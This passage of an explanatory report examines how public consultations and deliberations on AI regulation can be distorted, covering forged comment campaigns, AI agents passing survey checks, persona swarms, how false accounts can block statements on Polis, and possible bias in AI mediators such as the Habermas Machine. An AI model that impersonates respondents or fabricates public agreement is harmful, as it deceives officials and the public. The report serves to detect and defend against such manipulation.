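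The staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Only five answered. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch from so few answers. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four said they hadn't written.

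CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Clevinger had earlier described outreach to more than half a million people in the region. That comes to about one email for every 25 people contacted, a rate a genuine campaign could achieve. Klink said the aim was to inform residents about the rules' cost and make it easy for them to contact the board.

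Whether the named senders consented matters more than whether AI wrote the emails, though much of the coverage was about AI. If the three people who denied writing are right, someone misused their names, whether or not AI wrote the text. But if they had forgotten clicking a button, the emails were ordinary campaign letters, even if AI wrote them.

It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but a consultant has an interest in claiming that. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and many speakers at the meeting worried about the cost. Still, the proposal would have passed if two votes had gone the other way, so even a modest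 influence could have been enough.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

### How large a check needs to be

Three denials in five answers is 60%, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for all senders runs from about 15% to 95%. If only 15% of senders would deny writing their submissions, three or more denials in five answers would occur about one time in 40, and three or fewer would be about as rare if the rate were 95%.

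Even this range assumes that the five who answered were typical. People whose names were used without their permission have a strong reason to answer. If 20% of the emails were fake and the victims were six times as likely to answer as genuine senders, 60% of the answers would be denials. Victims could also be less likely to answer than genuine senders, because people who have never contacted the district may mistake its message for spam.

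To estimate the share of denials to within a margin *m*, officials need about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / *m*²

answers. That is 96 answers for a margin of 10 percentage points and 384 for a margin of 5. At California's response rate of 2.9%, getting 384 answers would mean contacting about 13,200 people, or two-thirds of the senders. It still wouldn't settle much, because nobody would know about the 97% who stayed silent.

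It is far better to contact fewer people and follow up with each more persistently. The table compares two checks that each get 384 answers, 10% of them denials. It assumes that every denied submission is fake and every confirmed one is genuine.

| | One email to 13,200 people | Repeated calls and letters to 480 people |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 2.9% | 80% |
| Denials | 38 | 38 |
| Share of fakes if everyone who stayed silent is genuine | 0.3% | 8% |
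| Share of fakes if everyone who stayed silent is fake | 97% | 28% |

At 15 minutes per person, the calls and letters would take 120 hours, or three weeks' work for one official. The consultation form has to ask for a phone number or postal address, and the checks should start within days, before people forget what they sent. If time is very short, 60 answers would still be useful. If all 60 people confirm that they sent their submissions, the rate of denial among people who answer is probably below 5%.

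Attempts to contact an invented person will go unanswered unless the forger controls the phone number or address. Officials should compare the campaign's response rate with that of a second sample of senders from outside the campaign. If 80% of the outside senders answer but only 40% of the campaign's senders do, the campaign's list probably contains people who don't exist or whose contact details are wrong.

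### A data centre for OpenAI and Oracle

Accounts of the British, Canadian and EU consultations on AI mention no invented or stolen identities, but they don't describe a check that would have found any. It is therefore unclear whether fake submissions have reached a consultation on AI safety.

The developers of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data centre in New Mexico expected to serve OpenAI and Oracle, need an air quality permit for its power supply. For *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, Bowling (2026) interviewed three people whom the project's canvassers had approached at places like petrol stations and shops. All three said they had expressed doubts or opposition, and had given an email address to receive more information. They then got emails thanking them for their public comments, and found identical letters of support in their names.

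According to *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments Submitted* (2026), someone also submitted a supportive comment in the name of an Albuquerque city councillor who opposes the project. Oracle says in its *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026) that it trains canvassers to submit comments only for residents who choose to take part. It adds that the disputed comments it had finished reviewing came from real residents who shared a name with someone else, and that others needed more investigation.

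By August the state's environment department had heard of about 42 possible frauds among more than 17,500 comments, according to Source NM's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined the whole record, and the results, which Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, raised doubts about far more of it:

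- Between 10,000 and 10,600 of the 17,419 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from 9,000 internet addresses, and most listed phone numbers from outside the state.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they hadn't authorised them.

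Only the last group comes close to proving fraud. A genuine template campaign would also produce thousands of identical letters from different addresses, though the phone numbers are odd. The 17 addresses averaged 276 comments each. A few people may have invented names, or a few campaign groups may have forwarded their supporters' letters. Torrez wrote that the findings don't establish who was responsible for any comment.

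If the two large groups don't overlap, removing both would leave only about 2,100 to 2,700 comments. The record therefore can't show how many New Mexicans support or oppose the data centre. Torrez asked the department to set the suspect comments aside and mark them as unverified, and to seek a ruling on whether they count as evidence of "significant public interest". Setting them aside is fairer than deleting them, since many may come from people who chose to write.

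### Paid survey panels and AI personas

Pollsters select whom to survey, but many online polls draw on panels of people who sign up to answer questions for money. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI agent can complete such surveys and pass the usual tests for careless or automated respondents. A small number of agents could turn a minority into a majority. If 48% of real respondents support approval before release, replacing 50 people in a poll of 1,000 with agents that always say yes would raise support to 50.6%.

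The control group in a deliberative poll is the most vulnerable to fake participants because its members never have to talk to anyone. If a fifth of the controls are AI agents whose answers never change, and news moves the real members by 4 points, the control group will appear to move only 3.2. Analysts will then attribute to deliberation 0.8 points of change that the news caused. Recruiting by post from an official register, as the Swiss assembly did, protects against this much better than trick questions in the survey.

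Researchers have also warned of "AI swarms", groups of AI-run personas that coordinate, adapt to the people they interact with and create a false appearance of agreement. A persona could post in a local forum for six months before replying to a consultation, which might make it more convincing than many real residents. Personas could also persuade real people to reply under their own names, which identity checks would not catch.

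### Why counting invites fakes

Suppose 1,000 real people reply to a consultation on requiring approval before release, 500 on each side. If the government reports percentages, anyone who adds 1,000 fake replies in favour can raise support from 50% to 75%. If it reports arguments, the same fakes add at most a few new arguments, which the forger could have sent under their own name. A forger would still have reason to send fake testimony, but little reason to send it in bulk.

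The number of submissions can influence a decision even when it has no formal role. The California board had no rule that the side with more emails wins, but to a politician 20,000 emails look like 20,000 voters. Officials should give decision-makers the arguments first and check a sample of submissions before releasing any totals. A minister who wants to know how many people care about an issue should pay for a survey that recruits respondents by post.

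### What each defence stops, and whom it shuts out

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Real names used with the person's own email address | Invented people with new email accounts | People without email, or whose message goes to spam |
| Identity check | Most invented people and stolen names | Real people whom a hidden sponsor recruited | People without documents, and insiders who fear exposure |
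| Call-back sample | Nothing directly, but it measures the problem | Any single fake outside the sample | Almost nobody |
| Disclosure of who organised and paid | Hidden sponsors who obey the law or get caught | Organisers who lie | Small groups that can't manage the paperwork |
| Text detection | Copied letters and swapped synonyms | Fluent machine-written fakes | Honest people who write with AI |

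Since August 2026, New Mexico has automatically emailed people who comment with an email address so that they can confirm the comment or report that they didn't send it. This would work well for cases like those in the canvassing complaints, because the residents had given their real addresses. A stricter version would leave a comment out of every total until the sender confirms it.

Identity checks are the strongest barrier to forgery, but some of the most valuable replies on AI safety might come from employees who have seen their company hide a problem, and they won't upload a passport to a public portal. They need a separate channel in which an official verifies who they are and keeps their names confidential. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warns more generally that measures against machine-written comments may put off real people.

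Disclosure rules can work even when nobody can prove that comments were forged. News from the States reports that New Mexico's ethics commission has sued the group Elevate New Mexico, alleging that it failed to register after spending at least $2,500 on lobbying for Project Jupiter permits during an earlier comment period. To win, the commission needs to show that the group spent the money and had a duty to register, but not that anyone faked a comment.

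Text detection is the least useful defence. Some agencies were nevertheless considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Goddard, 2026). Suppose 500 of 10,000 replies are machine-written fakes, and 30% of the 9,500 real people used AI to help them write. Actual detectors make mistakes, but even a perfect detector of AI text would flag 3,350 replies, 85% of them from real people.

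Officials running a consultation on frontier AI should confirm every email address and call back a sample of senders from each large campaign, whichever side it supports. Organisers who submit replies in bulk should name their funders and keep proof that each sender agreed. Officials should still read unconfirmed replies for their arguments.

Officials should remove any fakes they find from the totals, but should not hold them against the cause the fakes support. Otherwise anyone could discredit an opponent by submitting easily detected fakes that support the opponent's side.

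## Opinion-mapping platforms and AI mediators

Open consultations reach thousands of people who never talk to one another, while assemblies give a few dozen people time to talk. Some governments and AI companies use software to include more people while giving them more chance to respond to one another. On an opinion-mapping platform, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software identifies groups of people who vote alike and any statements that every group accepts. An AI mediator moderates a discussion or drafts statements meant to express what participants agree on. These tools prevent some of the failures of ordinary online debate, but they give considerable power to whoever runs them.

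### How Polis works

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known opinion-mapping platform, also called Polis, as a way to scale up deliberation. Taiwan used the platform when deciding how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyses votes from 119 Polis conversations and mentions five that ran alongside Austria's national climate assembly in 2022 and drew more than 5,000 people.

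A conversation about frontier AI would run as follows:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements, known as seeds, such as "Companies should need permission to release a more powerful model."
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can also add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on.
3. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells stay empty, because few people vote on everything.
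4. It reduces the matrix to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which participants differ most. The result is a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
5. A method called k-means clustering divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
6. The software scores each statement by how widely the groups accept it.

For each group, the score takes the number of agreements plus 1 and divides it by the number of votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

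score = ∏ (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. A group that has not voted counts as one-half.

Suppose 50 of 60 voters in one group and 30 of 40 in another agree with a statement. The score is 51/62 × 31/42, or about 0.61. Someone then creates 20 false accounts that vote like the second group on most statements, so the software puts them in that group, but all 20 disagree with this statement. The score falls to 51/62 × 31/62, or about 0.41. The table shows what else the 20 accounts could do.

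| What the 20 false accounts do | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.61 |
| Join the second group and agree | 83% | 0.68 |
| Join the first group and disagree | 67% | 0.46 |
| Join the second group and disagree | 67% | 0.41 |
| Form a third group and disagree | 67% | 0.03 |

Polis's scoring makes it much easier to block a statement than to promote one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the score should let even one small group block a statement, to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". This protects real minorities, but it also gives power to anyone who can fake a minority group. By default, Polis recognises participants by a browser cookie, so a person who clears it can vote again as someone new. Organisers who plan to use the scores should confirm participants' identities, as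 they would in a consultation.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 80% of each group accepts scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so organisers shouldn't compare scores between conversations or treat any fixed score as consensus.

Other formulas give different winners. Suppose 95% of one group and 60% of the other support one statement, while 74% of each group support a second. Ignoring the small correction for few votes, Polis scores them 0.57 and 0.55, so the first wins. A rule based only on support in the least favourable group would choose the second. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds other standards, such as whether the chosen statements omit some participants' views or repeat one another. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by another algorithm's summary than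 by the one from Polis.

### Why participants can't reply

Polis has no reply button, which protects the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues point out that replies make it easy to start quarrels and attack people personally. If someone on Polis writes that supporters of a halt are idiots, the others can only vote on the statement, and the moderator can remove it. A talkative participant also can't dominate by answering everyone else.

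But participants also can't ask for a reason or correct a mistake. Someone who notices a false claim can submit a statement contradicting it, but the software doesn't link the two, and many people will see only one of them. If most participants believe the false claim, it will get a high score, because the score measures only acceptance.

Agreement is also common on Polis. Among statements with votes from at least ten people other than the author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. As in ordinary polls, participants can support every aim without choosing between them.

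Tessler and colleagues criticise platforms like Polis for missing the reasoning behind people's views. Participants also spend little time on these platforms. In Gelauff's data, the typical first visit lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes, and fewer than one participant in ten came back. Taking part in this way is closer to answering a survey in which participants write some of the questions than to deliberating.

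According to the Computational Democracy Project, organisers usually pass the results on to a dialogue among citizens, interested parties or decision-makers. An AI safety process should do the same. An assembly could start with the ten most widely accepted statements and the ten most divisive, check the factual claims, and discuss the reasons.

### What the organiser and the software decide

The organiser of a typical Polis conversation wrote 23 seed statements. Opening seeds won a majority 70% of the time, compared with 84% for participants' own statements, so organisers don't seem to write only what everyone will like. But they still choose the subjects that early voters think about. If all the seeds on AI are about how polite chatbots are, participants may not realise they can propose a limit on how powerful AI systems become.

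Organisers also decide which new statements other participants can see. About half of the conversations used strict moderation, under which a statement stays hidden until the organiser approves it. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although the share in a typical conversation was lower. Many of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or nonsense. But Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to their statements, so an organiser could remove every call for a halt and the people who wrote them wouldn't know.

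The software then chooses what to show next. It favours statements that people agree with, so a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements, if they are otherwise equal. This saves people from reading unpopular statements, but ten early opponents could almost hide a proposal from everyone else. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements roughly equal weight. Gelauff was able to find the bug because the code is public.

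The number of opinion groups can be misleading too. Polis never looks for fewer than two, so it can't find that participants form a single group. Because it builds each new grouping on the previous one, the order in which votes arrive can also affect the result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched the reported one in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily better, but a headline saying the public has split into two camps over AI would need evidence beyond the map.

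### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used a modified version of Polis to write a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model, with public input. For the experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because such participants had caused problems in a trial run. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

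Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275. The researchers also wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, but they doubt that these affected the outcome much because there were so many others. Moderation probably mattered more. For example, moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was reasonable for training a chatbot, but it also removed a view about what AI systems should be able to do.

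Polis found two groups of participants. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group. They chose this number of ideas to make training and comparison easier. The scores had no natural cutoff for deciding which statements represented the public's will.

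*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses the objection, because the smaller of the two groups could block a principle, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group strongly oppose a principle and everyone else agrees, the principle scores 0.81 and passes.

The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. People who tried both models found them about equally helpful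 and harmless.

Public input changed a model, at least in an experiment. The researchers had no direct measure of how faithfully the model followed the principles, and participants did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict. A constitution also leaves power with whoever interprets it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73% of the time. The participants also wrote rules for a chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would let Anthropic build a more dangerous system.

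### A cheaper process, with experts

Another project, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), added explanations and expert advice. It used Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and judge one another's answers. Participants first learned about an issue, and the software found answers with support across demographic groups. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned these into draft rules for AI assistants. Experts revised the rules, members of the public commented on them, and a new sample of about 1,000 people voted.

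The team did this three times, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost around $10,000. That is less than $7 a person, a small fraction of what Snohomish County paid each member of its assembly. Between 75% and 81% of voters supported the final rules, and support was at least 70% in every age group, party and other category the team checked.

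These results show that such a process can be fast, cheap and broadly acceptable, but not that the rules were good or that voters had heard the best case against them. The organisers found the experts through their own contacts, and a company with a stake in AI rules could do the same. At this price, an organiser could run the process twice, with opposing sides each choosing the experts for one run, and compare the results.

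### Taiwan's alignment assembly

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan held what its government called an alignment assembly, a public deliberation on how AI should serve society. It focused on using AI to protect the integrity of information. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, later described it as a response to scams and fraudulent online ads made with generative AI. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists deepfakes and false information among the topics, along with the choice between stronger self-regulation by large platforms and other approaches.

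Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent the invitations by text message from the government's official number, 111. Tang says the ministry texted 200,000 random numbers, received thousands of valid responses and selected 447 participants who mirrored the population in gender, education, home region, occupation and other traits. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, reports that 12 of the 44 discussion groups consisted of digital practitioners. That is surely a larger share than in the population, so anyone using the combined figures should ask for the general public's answers separately.

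The groups met for an afternoon on Stanford's online platform, and 436 people completed surveys before and after. Tang says AI only facilitated, and that participants had to convince the others at their table of ten before an idea could go further.

A Japanese page, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, quotes the ministry's figures. After the discussion, 85.3% of participants agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for protecting information integrity, down 3.2 percentage points. Support for substantial fines when platforms damage information integrity by misusing AI fell 4.4 points to 85.5%. If participants' answers before and after correlated at 0.5, the margin of error for such a change is about 3 points, so the falls are barely larger than chance would produce. Most of the Taiwanese participants already wanted strict rules before the discussion, and their views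 hardly changed over the afternoon.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then discussed the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the transcript *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*. It makes sense to ask companies whether a proposal is workable, and publishing the transcript lets outsiders compare what the companies asked for with what the citizens wanted. Determining whether the assembly influenced a later law would also require the ministry's draft from before 23 March.

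### Automated moderation

The Taiwanese groups used Stanford's automated moderator in place of a human facilitator. The software runs the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk, steps in when someone is uncivil and takes the group through an agenda. It asks participants to decide some matters, such as whether they have covered the arguments on both sides.

In September 2021, 962 Americans in 104 groups used the platform to discuss climate and energy. Their views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly in favour of doing more about climate change. On 22 of 27 questions that sharply divided the parties, the changes differed significantly from those in a control group of 661. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, as they had at the Dallas event in 2019, which had human moderators. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people at other events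 had rated human moderation.

This is encouraging for organisers who can't afford 100 trained facilitators. But the events differed in subject, year and participants, so the comparison can't isolate the moderator's effect. A better test would randomly assign groups at the same event to a human moderator or the software. If around 28% of participants never spoke, as in the American college poll, organisers could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in that share with 220 people under each type of moderator.

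The software is probably best at tracking things it can measure, such as speaking time. A good human facilitator might notice that someone has stopped talking because of a sneer, or that the group is avoiding a subject. An organiser using automated facilitation should have a few people ready to join a group when a participant asks for help.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, and published experiments on it in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach understanding through reasoned discussion. The system works from written opinions rather than running a conversation. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might share. A second model predicts how each member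 would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.

Members see the winning statement, or a few of the leading ones, and write criticisms. The system then drafts revised statements and holds another simulated election. Members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

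In the 2024 experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI mediator's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals. The AI took seconds to produce a statement, compared with several minutes for a human. Groups were also less divided afterwards.

The statements written after the opening paragraphs weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but those written after the criticisms gave minority views more than their proportional weight. This could help people the majority would otherwise ignore. It might also reward members who object strategically, so organisers should test whether one persistent critic can pull the text away from what the other four want.

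The developers repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, and groups shifted in the same direction on some topics. The assembly did not present expert evidence to participants, so it tested whether a machine can find common ground among the opinions people already have. On frontier AI, many of those opinions would be based on headlines, so even a well-written statement of them would be uninformed.

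### Whether mediation hides disagreement

Suppose three members of a group want federal approval before companies release powerful AI models, and two want companies to rely on their own tests. A mediator proposes, "Powerful AI systems need proper safety checks before release." All five sign, but they still disagree about who does the checking and whether anyone can block a release.

Dong and colleagues measure this kind of vagueness by describing a concrete case and asking people whether the statement would allow it. If a share *p* says yes, disagreement about the case is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when they split evenly. If two of the five think the statement lets a company release a model after only its own tests, disagreement is 0.96, even though the group has agreed on the statement's wording.

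The researchers then used four Polis conversations and the Habermas Machine data to test whether vague statements win more support, and found that they don't. In the Polis data, vaguer statements were no more popular across groups. In the Habermas Machine data, fewer people strongly agreed with vaguer statements and more agreed slightly or were neutral, while opposition hardly changed.

This weakens the suspicion that these tools succeed by being vague, but any particular statement could still be vague. The judges were AI-simulated people, whose scores in a test on another subject correlated only moderately with those of real people, at 0.48. A mediator can also hide disagreement by writing precisely about what everyone accepts and leaving out what they dispute.

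Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are. Enríquez and colleagues add that minority views are often under-represented in both models' training text and their summaries. An assembly using an AI mediator should therefore ask it for two texts, one on where members agree and one on where they differ, and check the second as carefully as the first.

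Another experiment tried to help people accept a decision they had opposed. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer that asked people about their lives and their views on work policies. A model predicted each person's support for a proposal and placed that person on a map, where others could hear excerpts from the interview. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the map considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, though they weren't consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed.

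Helping people accept a fair defeat is valuable. But a ministry could show the same moving stories after a slanted process, and people might accept that result more readily too. Organisers should report whether people felt the process was legitimate separately from evidence that it was.

### Logs, alternative models and vetoes

Organisers can make these tools much easier to check by keeping better logs. Gelauff found that Polis data record what happened but almost never when. A useful log would record every seed, every moderation decision with its time and reason, which statements each participant saw, and each recalculation of the groups. For a mediator, it would include the model version, its instructions, all drafts and the predicted rankings. An auditor could then see whether a moderator had rejected one side's statements more often, or whether the mediator had drafted a stricter proposal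 and discarded it.

A log would also explain smaller discrepancies, such as why the two opinion groups in the Anthropic experiment add up to 1,094 people when only 1,002 took part. The software may have counted some people twice, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm that. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register sets a partial example by linking to the Polis code and a description of its method, which lets people examine the software but not what an organiser did with it.

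Logs record only what the chosen tool produced, so organisers should rerun the analysis with other settings or models. For Polis, they can divide participants into two, three, four and five groups and note which statements stay near the top each time. For a mediator, they can give the same opinions to models from different developers and ask participants to rate the statements without knowing which model wrote each one. If one model's statements always favour lighter regulation, the cause is probably something other than the participants' views. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because they may have learned the same bias from similar text.

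Participants know what they meant, so they can catch errors that neither method would reveal. Fulay and colleagues let people correct their predicted position on the map. An AI mediator should offer a similar check by asking each participant, "Does this statement include your view?" Anyone who says no could require the organisers to remove them from the count of supporters and publish their objection.

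This should let participants refuse to be described as part of a consensus, but not veto the recommendation itself. Otherwise one member of an organised movement could block every result. Before they sign, participants should also judge two or three concrete cases, using the test from Dong and colleagues, because people can honestly approve a sentence without noticing that others read it differently.

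### When an AI company supplies the mediator

Google DeepMind researchers wrote the main assessments of the Habermas Machine, and Anthropic staff helped run and evaluate the public constitution experiment. This is normal for new technology, and both teams described limitations. The same arrangement would be a much more serious problem in a deliberation on whether companies like theirs should need approval to release a model.

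In the Habermas Machine, bias could enter before any voting. If none of the 32 drafts mentions approval, the winning draft can't include it. The system's predictions could also be biased if it overestimates how much supporters of strict rules would like a mild compromise. Participants wouldn't notice either bias, because they see only the winner or a few leading drafts. A developer that trains its models to sound moderate on political questions may unintentionally get a mediator that treats moderation as common ground.

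Organisers can test for such a bias beforehand. They could write sets of opinions about whether AI models need approval before release, then make a second version that differs only in being about medical devices, and have the mediator draft statements from both. If 60% of the statements about medical devices include mandatory approval but only 45% of those about AI do, the mediator is treating its maker's industry more leniently. With 1,000 sets of opinions in each version, the margin of error on that gap is about 4 points. Organisers should keep the opinions secret so that no supplier can train a model to pass the test.

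Weinberg points out that AI tools for public deliberation have no established standard or certification, and that public bodies often lack the staff to examine what they buy. A few AI laboratories and technology firms control most of the infrastructure. Until that changes, the oversight committee should choose the AI mediator, and the contract should give the committee the right to inspect the logs and publish what it finds.

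An open-weight model, which organisers can download and run on their own computers, is a better choice than a company's online service because the supplier can't change it partway through the deliberation and critics can repeat the analysis. But AI companies make open-weight models too, and they still have an interest in the result, even though they have less control.

The best safeguard is to have participants choose between the AI's draft and one that a member or an independent writer has produced from the same opinions, without knowing which is which. In the 2024 experiments, participants often preferred the human draft, even when amateurs had written it. In an assembly of 40, saving a few minutes hardly matters, so members should write their own recommendations and use an AI mediator only for suggestions. With 10,000 participants, software is hard to avoid, and the case for testing it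 independently is much stronger.
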